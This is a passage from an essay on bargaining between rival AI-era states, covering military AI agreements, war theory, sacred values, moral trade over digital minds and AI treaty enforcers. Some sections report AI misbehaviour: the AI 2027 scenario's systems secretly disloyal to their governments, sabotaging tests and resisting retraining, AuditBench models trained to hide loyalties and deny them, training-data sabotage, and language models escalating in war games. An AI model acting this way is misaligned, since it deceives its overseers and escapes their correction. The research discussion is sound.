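Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent gave two very different versions of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer launched a swarm of drones that then chose their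 own targets, that would break the first version but satisfy the second. The two governments could each believe they had kept the agreement while following different rules, as German princes did after 1555.

Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps, a technology scholar at Cornell University, had told ABC News after the September summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very hard (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

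### Human control and disagreement about values

An agreement on human control specifies who makes a decision but almost nothing about what they should decide. A president could personally order an attack on a rival's data centres to free the digital minds inside, and the attack would fully comply with the agreement. Intent-aligned systems would act on either country's answers to value questions while remaining under human control.

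The agreement could still help two states coexist. If both kept it, a software error would be less likely to start a war that neither wanted, and officials would have time to use the new channel. Both states would benefit whatever they think about surveillance or enhancement, which probably explains why they could agree on it first. The agreement is at most one part of a modus vivendi, comparable to the "peaceful coexistence" that Soviet leaders offered the West while still expecting communism to win.

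Nothing public yet shows that the agreement would pass Rawls's test. If one side came to believe that its machines made better and faster military decisions than its officers did, it would have to accept a disadvantage to keep humans involved. It might do so if it thought only people should decide to kill. Bessent presented the agreement as important but gave no such reason for it.

The phrase "always under human control" contains one value judgment, that software should not decide for itself. Washington and Beijing can easily share that judgment as long as both treat AI as a tool. If one of them later concluded that some digital minds were persons, it would have to ask whether those minds may refuse orders or leave their owners, and a promise to keep all AI under human control would become part of the dispute.

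## Can rival states bargain over values?

Governments that can't agree on a moral question may still be able to make a deal about it. The strict state might drop its objections to some foreign data centres if the permissive state improved conditions in others, without either changing its views on digital minds. Political scientists have worked out when some deal must exist, and their answer gives more reason for hope than the history of war does.

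### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives, cities and money. Two governments that fight end up with some division of whatever they fought over, and both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. This is true even if one of them expects to gain from the war, because a deal could give it the same gain without the losses. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to include what stopped them from making a deal.

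In Fearon's model, two states dispute how to divide a single stake, worth 1 to each. Suppose the stake is all the data centres in third countries, and the states disagree about what share of them should follow the strict state's law on digital minds. If they fight, the strict state wins with probability *p*, and the winner sets the rule everywhere. Whoever wins, the war does harm worth *a* to the strict state and *b* to the permissive state, both as shares of the stake.

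The strict state can expect *p* - *a* from a war, so it should accept any larger share. The permissive state can expect 1 - *p* - *b*. It gets whatever the strict state doesn't, so it should accept any deal that gives the strict state less than *p* + *b*. The bargaining range is therefore every division that gives the strict state between *p* - *a* and *p* + *b*, since both states do better under these than in a war.

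For example, let *p* be 0.6 and let each side's cost be 0.1. The strict state expects 0.5 from a war and the permissive state expects 0.3, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If they settle on 0.6, each gets 0.1 more than it expects from fighting. The width of the range equals the two costs combined, because that is what the states save by staying at peace.

The model measures each government's losses from war relative to the value of what is at stake. Suppose both governments come to care ten times as much about digital minds, while a war would still kill the same number of people. Each government's relative loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the range of agreements both would accept shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. Stronger moral conviction can therefore leave less room for agreement without making either government less rational.

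A narrow range can be enough, since the two sides need only one deal, but it leaves little room for error about who would win. Suppose the strict state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the permissive state thinks it has a 45% chance, so at least one of them is too optimistic. With costs of 0.1, the strict state wants at least 0.5 and the permissive state will concede up to 0.65, so they can still agree. With costs of 0.01, the strict state wants at least 0.59 and the permissive state will concede no more than 0.56, which rules out a deal.

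Talking might not correct the error. Each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and Fearon pointed out that each can gain by exaggerating them. AI may make this worse. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to a conflict between AI systems and people, and argues that war is more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two states that relied on AI for defence would have the same difficulty judging each other.

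A government can also exaggerate how much it cares. If the strict state's relative cost falls to 0.01 and the permissive state's stays the same, the range runs from 0.59 to 0.7, and the strict state can hold out for a larger share. This gives it a reason to overstate its horror at the permissive state's data centres.

Unlike moral conviction, nuclear weapons make rival states more willing to compromise. If each side would lose more in a war than the whole stake is worth to it, both are better off accepting any division than fighting. But a government that believed billions of digital minds were at risk might value the stake more than anything it could lose in a war.

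### Issues that seem impossible to divide

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Suppose instead they are arguing over a treaty clause that either recognises digital minds as persons or doesn't. The strict state gets 1 or 0, and neither number lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the treaty recognises them, the permissive state gets nothing and would rather fight for its expected 0.3. If it doesn't, the strict state gets nothing and would rather fight for its expected 0.5.

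The problem disappears if one side is much stronger. If the strict state had a 95% chance of winning, the permissive state's 5% chance of winning would be worth less than the 0.1 it would lose by fighting, so it would give way. All-or-nothing issues are therefore most dangerous between states of similar strength.

Fearon mentioned abortion and the choice of a king of Spain as possible examples of issues that do not allow compromise, but found neither wholly convincing. States can usually add something else to a deal, such as money. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

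These methods often fail for political reasons. A quarrel over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken too many conventions to work. Princes once bought and sold provinces freely, but later leaders had to answer to nationalist publics. Fearon concluded that when an issue cannot be divided, the cause is usually domestic politics more than the nature of the issue.

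Taking turns would work badly for digital minds, because a mind that its owner deleted in a permissive year would not come back in a strict one. A lottery would avoid this problem. Powell (2006) used one in *War as a Commitment Problem* to argue that no issue is truly indivisible. War over an all-or-nothing prize is already a lottery, but a destructive one. The two states could instead draw lots with the same odds, giving the strict state a 60% chance of getting its clause. Its expected result would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the permissive state's from 0.3 to 0.4.

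The state that loses the lottery gets nothing, but it can still start a war, which would be worth 0.3 to the permissive state or 0.5 to the strict one. Each side can foresee this, so neither has much reason to trust the lottery. Powell therefore sees indivisibility as a commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. He compares the lottery to arbitration between two companies, which saves them the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can ignore the result.

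Powell's argument works if governments care only about the odds of each outcome. A government that regards digital minds as persons might also care how it reached the outcome. It would have to tell its voters that it had staked billions of lives on a random draw, and many of them might find this monstrous even at good odds. Powell mentions research by Ron Hassner, who thinks people often see sacred places as indivisible and argues that disputed land comes to seem more indivisible the longer a dispute lasts. If the same is true of moral questions, rival states should find it easier to bargain over digital minds now, while few voters have strong views about them.

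### Offering money for a sacred value

Side payments are the most obvious way to widen a deal, but they can backfire when people hold a value sacred, meaning they refuse to trade it for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

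All the participants opposed the compromises, but some ruled them out absolutely. 46% of the settlers said that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit to their people. Among the students, 54% took a similar view of Jerusalem and of the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. Around four-fifths of the refugees took this view of the right of return.

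The researchers divided each group at random into three. One third considered a peace deal that required a painful compromise. Another third considered the same deal with an added benefit, usually money. The remaining third considered the first deal, but with the other side also giving up something it held sacred, in a way that brought no material gain. The table gives one set of deals for each group. All were hypothetical and would have created a Palestinian state beside Israel.

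| Group | Compromise | Added money | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel abandons its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |
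| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |

As an economist would expect, the added benefit made people who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

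Symbolic concessions worked better with absolutists. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal. Among the refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters, though the evidence that average support fell was weaker. Participants did not think a symbolic concession made a deal more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the deal doesn't explain the effect.

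The experiments measured anger and support for violence. They didn't test whether anyone would vote for a deal, and a person can be less angry about a treaty and still reject it. The offers also all went to people who would have to give up a sacred value. If the strict state paid the permissive state to protect digital minds, the money would go to a government that regarded those minds as property. That government would be like the participants who were not absolutists, whose opposition fell when the deal got better.

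### What this implies about governments

Officials negotiate for a living, but they too may reject an offer that enraged their citizens. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes how members of the same research team put similar questions to Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding, he refused more firmly, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

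Leaders generally answered as their publics had, except that they wanted material terms to follow the symbolic concession. This evidence comes from only a few interviews, and politicians who talk to researchers may also be bargaining. But the same order worked in a well-known case. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, yet it refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews. That September, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave a speech that Atran and Axelrod call half-hearted, since he claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. The speech was enough to start a reconciliation, and German payments followed.

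Atran and Axelrod also found that policymakers readily described their own values as sacred but underestimated how sacred other people's were. Before making an offer, a government could ask its AI to study a rival's speeches and laws for sacred values. This might help the government avoid accidental insults, though it could also use the knowledge to offend the rival deliberately.

*What Sustains Wars* (2025), a more recent paper in this line of research, predicts that business-like negotiation will fail in the most intractable conflicts. A large survey from the same region gives more reason for hope. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals in the spring of 2022. For each of eight issues, including settlements, water, prisoners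 and holy sites, a deal either changed or kept the existing arrangement, which gave 256 possible combinations. The researchers estimated how much each public valued each change and found that 55 combinations were better than the status quo for both.

In the deal with the largest joint gains, Palestinians recognised Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. In return, everyone could move freely between Israel, the West Bank and Gaza and worship at the holy sites, and both sides released prisoners. Settlement building, borders and the status of Jerusalem stayed as they were. Both publics could therefore gain by linking several issues and leaving the most contentious ones alone. All 55 deals included the recognition of Israel, which fits the earlier finding that symbolic concessions matter.

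However, Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people would trade one issue against another, which the absolutists in the 2007 experiments refused to do. Their results are also averages, and a deal can please the average citizen while enraging a large minority. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. Violence also seems to reduce the number of deals that both sides would accept. Fewer than 30 deals were acceptable both to Palestinians and to Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, compared with 99 for Palestinians and other Israelis. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so opinions may have hardened since.

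A minority of absolutists can stop a government from making a deal that most citizens would accept. Ehud Barak, Israel's prime minister during peace talks with Syria in late 1999, reportedly backed away from giving up the Golan Heights, explaining, "My people won't understand." An autocrat can more easily ignore absolutists, unless his own authority rests on the value they hold sacred. The experiments are good evidence that a cash offer can make a moral dispute worse, but they don't show that governments with conflicting values can't bargain.

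### How moral trade creates something to share

In Fearon's model, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two sides benefit from a deal only by avoiding what they would lose in a war. People with different values can often do better, because they don't care equally about the same things. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary contest between two movements. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if this means removing most of their habitats. Whichever movement first controls a very powerful AI will be able to impose its view.

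Each movement has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so it can expect 50 from the contest. The ecologists care more about keeping every species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. The welfarists would rate this outcome at 60, and the ecologists might also rate it at about 60, because they would keep most of what they care about. Each side would then get about 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

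The two ratings add up to 120, compared with 100 for the winner and loser of a contest. Both movements would therefore prefer the deal even if fighting did no damage and used no resources. The gain comes from diminishing returns. Each side meets its most important wishes first, so the last part of a total victory is worth little to the winner and a great deal to the loser.

The split still depends on power. Tomasik considers a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. He uses a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists get about 88, compared with the 80 they could expect from fighting, and the welfarists get about 34, compared with 20. Both sides gain, but Tomasik accepts that such bargains follow the principle that might makes right. The animals have no say, and digital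 minds would be in the same position if two governments negotiated over them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a much larger example, in which most people in the far future want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, which would give it all the space it needed, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy that people can reach, which is nearly everything. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine, even if one had been far weaker than the other.

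The galaxies are easy to divide because the majority doesn't mind what happens in them. The strict state, however, cares about what happens outside its own territory, so it would have to bargain over how the permissive state treated digital minds, not over land or computing power.

Rivals can also share the same resources if they find a hybrid good, one thing that satisfies both. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Splitting their resources would give each group half of what it could have had, but using them to create people who are both blissful and wise may give each group nearly all of it.

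### When there is little to trade

States gain least from trade when both want ever more of the same resources and can't use them for both purposes at once. Suppose one state wanted to fill as much of the universe as possible with minds in a state of bliss, and another wanted to fill it with minds doing mathematics. If each valued additional resources equally no matter how much it already had, a guaranteed half of the universe would be worth as much to it as a 50% chance of the whole. The two states would then gain from a compromise only by avoiding the losses of fighting, so the only deals acceptable to both would be those in the narrow range in Fearon's model. They could still gain a little from trade if they needed different materials, for example if one mainly wanted stars for energy and the other planets for metal.

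A few possible values would favour a gamble over dividing resources. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this person, half of all matter would produce only a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth half the maximum, so they would rather fight than split it. Tomasik thinks values like this are rare.

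Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both value worship above everything but worship different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either worshipper could trade better with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship can serve both gods. German Catholics and Lutherans had this problem after 1555, since they shared most of their religion and wanted the same bishoprics.

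AI might make trade harder as well as easier. It could find deals that human negotiators would miss, but it could also make people so rich that they had satisfied all their limited wants. They might then be left with wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that long reflection could lead more people to moral views that always favour using more resources. If so, states would gain more by bargaining before they became that rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure how many people would adopt such views. Most governments today want security and prosperity for a particular territory, which leaves plenty to trade.

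### Surveillance, enhancement and digital minds

States could bargain over many parts of surveillance. A government that scans every message at home could agree to exempt messages from the other country's citizens, or to stop selling its scanning software abroad. In return it might get intelligence about terrorists or access to a market. A possible compromise is software that searches only for a short list of threats and deletes everything else, which could provide much of the security with less intrusion. Bargaining becomes harder if one state demands that the other stop watching its own dissidents. A ruling party that relies on surveillance to stay in power would risk its survival by agreeing, and no concession could make up for that. Still, the Soviet bloc accepted human-rights language at Helsinki in 1975 as part of a wider deal.

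Enhancement is also easy to divide in a bargain, because a treaty could treat each technique separately. The state that permits embryo selection for intelligence could agree to turn away parents from the state that bans it, and the other state could agree in return to admit enhanced people as students and workers on equal terms. But if both governments wanted enhanced scientists and soldiers to stay ahead of each other, each would lose whatever the other gained. They could still agree on a limit if both disliked competing this way, as states have done with weapons. If one state thought enhancement was good in itself, it would want something in exchange for the limit.

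The treatment of digital minds offers the most promising trades but also leaves the hardest disagreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that improving the lives of digital beings may cost very little, so a minority that cares about them could pay an indifferent majority to do it. Suppose a company could train its software without causing distress by using 2% more computing power. The permissive state would lose little by requiring this, and the strict state could cover the cost with chips or cash. Where no painless method existed, the two states could adopt another of Tomasik's ideas and allow a painful method only after a company had shown an ethics committee a clear need for it.

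Parliament set a precedent for this kind of payment when it freed the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies and paid their owners £20 million. Some abolitionists objected that this treated people as lawful property, and citizens of the strict state might object to paying for the release of digital minds for the same reason. The permissive state might also create more minds to be paid for freeing them.

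A hybrid, software that works hard and enjoys it, also seems possible. It would satisfy a strict state that objected only to suffering. But a state that objected to ownership would see contented workers who could not leave, and might think their contentment made the wrong worse. Even if this state negotiated painless training and a ban on deletion for every digital mind in the world, it could still believe they were all slaves.

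## Could AI make such bargains hold?

Suppose the permissive state offers to train its digital minds painlessly if the strict state pays for it. The strict state can't see inside its rival's data centres, so it may be paying for nothing. The permissive state may also abandon the deal in five years, once it is strong enough to ignore complaints. Either hidden information or a promise the strict state can't trust could stop the two states from making the deal.

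Within a country, courts and police deal with both problems. A judge can order a company to open its books and make it pay if it breaks a contract. Governments have occasionally created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. But rival great powers have never trusted a common body with enough force to bind them all. Some people hope AI could deal with both problems for them.

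### How an AI enforcer might work

The idea is speculative, since nobody has built such a system or knows how capable it would have to be. Two states might approach it in stages, starting by letting each other's AI inspect their systems. Engineers can copy a planning system, question it thousands of times and examine its weights, the trained parameters that determine what it does. They can't do that with a foreign minister who may be bluffing. If the permissive state said it would fight to keep its data centres, the strict state could check whether its rival's war-planning system recommended fighting. The inspecting software could report that one answer and then erase everything else it had seen, which a human inspector can't do.

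The states could train a successor AI together, so that neither had to rely on a system its rival had built alone. They would agree on its rules, watch each other's engineers and share custody of the finished weights. For example, each might hold half of an encryption key, so that neither could retrain the system without the other.

Finally, they would give the system the power to enforce their terms. It might control weapons, or the chips in every large data centre, where it would block any training program that the treaty forbids. The permissive state would then be unable to break its promise even if it regretted making it.

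Modest versions of this last step already exist. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a framework in which an AI agent must prove that an operation respects agreed limits, and a computer checks the proof before the operation runs. The guarantee covers only the cases that a formal model of the system allows. It therefore suits limits that programmers can state exactly, such as who may read a file, but nobody knows how to write "no digital mind suffers" in that form.

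*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The devices could check compliance without revealing secrets, but they would need enclosures that even a determined government couldn't break into.

### The treaty system in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race between the United States and China, has the best-known depiction of an AI enforcer. In both of its endings, the rivals' AI systems jointly design a successor called Consensus-1 to keep the peace.

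In one ending, the two governments believe that Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish. But the systems that designed it had secretly stopped serving their governments. Consensus-1 inherits those systems' aims and later kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, the American system is loyal to the people who run it, but the Chinese system secretly isn't. The two systems design Consensus-1 to uphold the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Each country replaces its old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. The countries don't need to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own machines.

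A scenario is not evidence that any of this would work, but this one does distinguish whether a treaty holds from whom it serves. In both endings, Consensus-1 upholds the deal between its designers, which is not the deal the Chinese government thought it had signed. The scenario doesn't explore what would happen if both systems were intent-aligned. That would remove this kind of betrayal but not the governments' own disagreement.

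The failed negotiations earlier in the story may be more realistic. American diplomats say they could prove the Chinese system disloyal if they had its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then suggest tests that China can run itself. The system passes, but the Americans point out that it may have sabotaged the tests.

### Why rivals might not trust the enforcer

Inspection is currently the weakest stage, because a state can have a model's weights without knowing how the model will behave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used another model to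 write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools that looked inside the model scored below 58%. Almost all the improvement disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But a government hiding a loyalty in a treaty system would try much harder than these researchers did.

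An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, whose inspectors could tell permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on all sides would accept.

Treaties can work without perfect inspection. If cheating on an ordinary clause would bring heavy penalties, a 58% chance of detection may be enough to deter it. This reasoning is weak for the enforcer itself, because a state that discovers a hidden loyalty in the system that controls its weapons may be unable to do anything about it.

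Joint training could let either side sabotage the system by slipping in examples that teach it to favour that side under rare conditions. Each side could check the other's contribution, but its rival would want to check the tools it used. The states could build separate tools and accept only results that both sets of tools produced. This would make sabotage harder, though both sets might miss the same flaw.

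Leaders would also have to accept an AI enforcer. By then they may already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so handing over a little more might not seem strange, especially if the alternative was war. But leaders trust an intent-aligned system because it does what they want, and an enforcer is useful only if it will refuse to help them break the bargain. An enforcer that controlled weapons would also fit badly with the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

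### Could the enforcer arrive in time?

AI may make promises harder to believe long before it can enforce them. If the balance of power can shift within months, a promise may become worthless just as quickly, and a state that is falling behind has a reason to fight while it still can.

Higher stakes also give both sides a stronger reason to negotiate. A government that expects its rival to outgun it within a year may accept an imperfect treaty, but the rival may prefer to wait until it can dictate terms. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause, and the leading American company asks, "Why stop when we are winning?" The outcome depends on whether enforcement technology improves faster than one state's lead grows, and nobody has good evidence about that.

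In the meantime, a leading state could try to reassure others on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might credibly promise not to trample other countries once its AI made this easy. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the specification they train their models to follow. But trained models sometimes don't behave as their specification describes, and other countries would need some way to check.

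### What inspectors can verify today

Most verification research concerns what AI chips are doing, which is easier to measure than a model's goals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of assurance that states could combine: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. They think that each could eventually give meaningful evidence on its own, but that a cheating state could probably evade the technical ones today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

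*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows both the promise and the weakness of sensors. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and took recordings while the chip idled and while it ran a model for users. He then fitted a detector to these permitted activities, without giving it any examples of training. The detector still caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

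The detector can also fail unnoticed. If the chip's owner secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the detector learns to accept training as permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed the best-disguised run. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

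Measuring how much computing a machine does is harder than recognising the pattern of its work, because some operations use much less energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an owner could run without using more power than honest work might explain. With only a power meter, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

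These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as violations came to need fewer chips, finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Research is even harder to police. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, and that no known technique could find every cluster of that size.

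A treaty about values may need to catch much smaller violations than an arms treaty does. A few hidden missiles seldom change who would win a war, so states can tolerate some cheating on arms treaties. But if the strict state regards each digital mind as a person, even a small secret computing cluster could hold many victims.

Sensors can't measure suffering either. The two states could instead approve one training program and use a detector like Kimpson's to check that nothing else ran on the declared chips. The detector flags any departure from the approved work without having to identify what replaced it. The governments would still have to agree beforehand that the program was painless.

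### Conflicts that neither government wanted

Even if each state's AI faithfully tried to do what its government wanted, two such systems could still start a conflict that neither government would have approved on reflection. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments nearly caused a nuclear war that both thought would be a catastrophe. He thinks smarter leaders alone might not have removed the danger.

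One cause is that negotiators can follow different rules about what is fair. In the earlier example of two states dividing a stake, any deal that gave the strict state between 0.5 and 0.7 was better for both than war. But the strict state's AI might refuse anything below 0.65 because its rule is to divide the stake in proportion to how much each side cares, while the permissive state's AI might refuse to concede more than 0.55 because its rule favors a nearly equal split. Each rule is reasonable, and each system holds firm so that others can't exploit it. The states would then go to war over a difference that either government might gladly have given up.

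Different expectations can have the same effect. One system may expect its threat to be taken seriously while the other, trained against different opponents, treats it as a bluff.

If the systems are left to work out a common rule for themselves, choosing it is another bargain that can fail in the same way, because any rule favours one side. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He suggests that developers agree on compatible training methods early, while they can't tell which side a given rule will favour. Advanced systems might also reason their way to a fair compromise, though he doubts that developers can count on it.

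An intent-aligned system should ask its government before doing anything irreversible, which would prevent many such conflicts. Asking would not help if an attack left no time for it, or if the system wrongly thought it already knew the answer. A government might also approve a rigid negotiating position without understanding where it could lead.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise warn that aligning each system with its own user doesn't prevent conflict between users whose interests differ. They describe a simulation in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. In another experiment, models shared resources such as a fishing lake, and the best model avoided exhausting them only 54% of the time. Developers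 have since replaced these models, and a game is a poor guide to how a government would use AI in a crisis. The results are mainly a reason to test how newer systems interact, since developers usually test them alone.

Training could make bargains harder to reach if developers rewarded a system for beating its rivals rather than for doing well itself. The system might learn to value its rivals' losses for their own sake. It would then count the damage a war did to the other side as a benefit, and there might be no deal that both systems preferred to fighting.

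### Threats

Any technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Carrying out a threat usually harms the state that made it, so the target has some reason to doubt it. If a machine will carry out the threat whatever its owner later wants, the target loses that reason for doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that tools for committing American AI to good behaviour might also help adversaries coerce the United States.

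A state that cares about suffering is especially vulnerable to threats. The permissive state could threaten to create a billion digital minds in torment unless the strict state gave up territory. It would need only computing power, not an army, and the more its rival cared about suffering, the more effective the threat would be. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, both sides think they have improved the world.

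An extortionist has to carry out a threat only if the target refuses to give in. The target may refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff, or because it has committed never to give in. Refusing is often a good defence, because it leaves an extortionist with nothing to gain. As Hammond and colleagues note, commitments can therefore be used to protect against threats as well as to make them. The danger is greatest when both sides commit before learning what the other has done, because one machine must then refuse and the other must punish the refusal.

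Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few executed threats could cancel the gains from trade between moral views. Many people think that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, and terrible experiences may also take fewer resources to produce than experiences good enough to make up for them. Suppose, for illustration, that using a unit of computing power to create torment does 100 times as much harm as using it to create happiness does good. If states used 99% of their computing power to create happiness and 1% to carry out threats of torment, the harm would slightly outweigh the good.

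The argument depends on how one weighs suffering and how often threats would fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject deeply, and that researchers publish little about it because discussion could encourage threats. But the people who care most could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat, because they would keep making concessions to prevent it.

Two states could ask their enforcer to punish extortion, but it would need to tell a threat from an ordinary offer. If the permissive state planned to build a data centre anyway, it could fairly ask for payment to cancel the project. If it planned the project only because its rival would hate it, the same request would be extortion. An enforcer that could read both governments' plans might be able to tell the difference. But a state that expected to profit from threats would have little reason to sign a treaty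 that punished them.

### A bargain that nobody can reopen

An enforcer that worked perfectly would bring a different danger, lock-in, in which some values or institutions become practically impossible to change. Once two states had a settlement that both could accept, each might prefer making it permanent to risking a future challenge. Small agreements about chips or weapons could grow, perhaps quickly, into a settlement of almost everything.

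The terms of a bargain would reflect who held power when it was made. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the American system gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. The small committee that controls the system wonders whether the system's rules should serve all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids the question. If AI systems were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world between themselves and leave everyone else with nothing.

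Later generations could improve older settlements. If the slave-trading powers of 1780 had built a machine to protect one another's property in enslaved people forever, British abolitionists could have won over the public and Parliament without freeing anyone. A government that signed a permanent treaty on digital minds before anyone understood them would also risk making a moral mistake it couldn't correct.

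States could limit this risk by giving the treaty an expiry date or allowing amendments by mutual agreement. They could also give the enforcer no power over what citizens may say or believe, so that public opinion could still change. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which would make the system harder to abuse. But each safeguard would weaken the treaty. A state that expected to be stronger when the treaty expired could wait, and a rival that foresaw this would again have a reason to fight first.

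## Would the rivalry follow the pattern of the Cold War?

If two nuclear-armed states can neither conquer each other nor trust each other enough to make a lasting bargain, they can still compete for influence over other countries. The strict state could try to persuade those countries to protect digital minds, while the permissive state could argue that software is property. The United States and the Soviet Union competed similarly over capitalism and communism for about forty years. Talk of a "cold war" has revived with the rivalry between the United States and China, and AI has become a prominent part of it, as Heeks and He noted in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2024).

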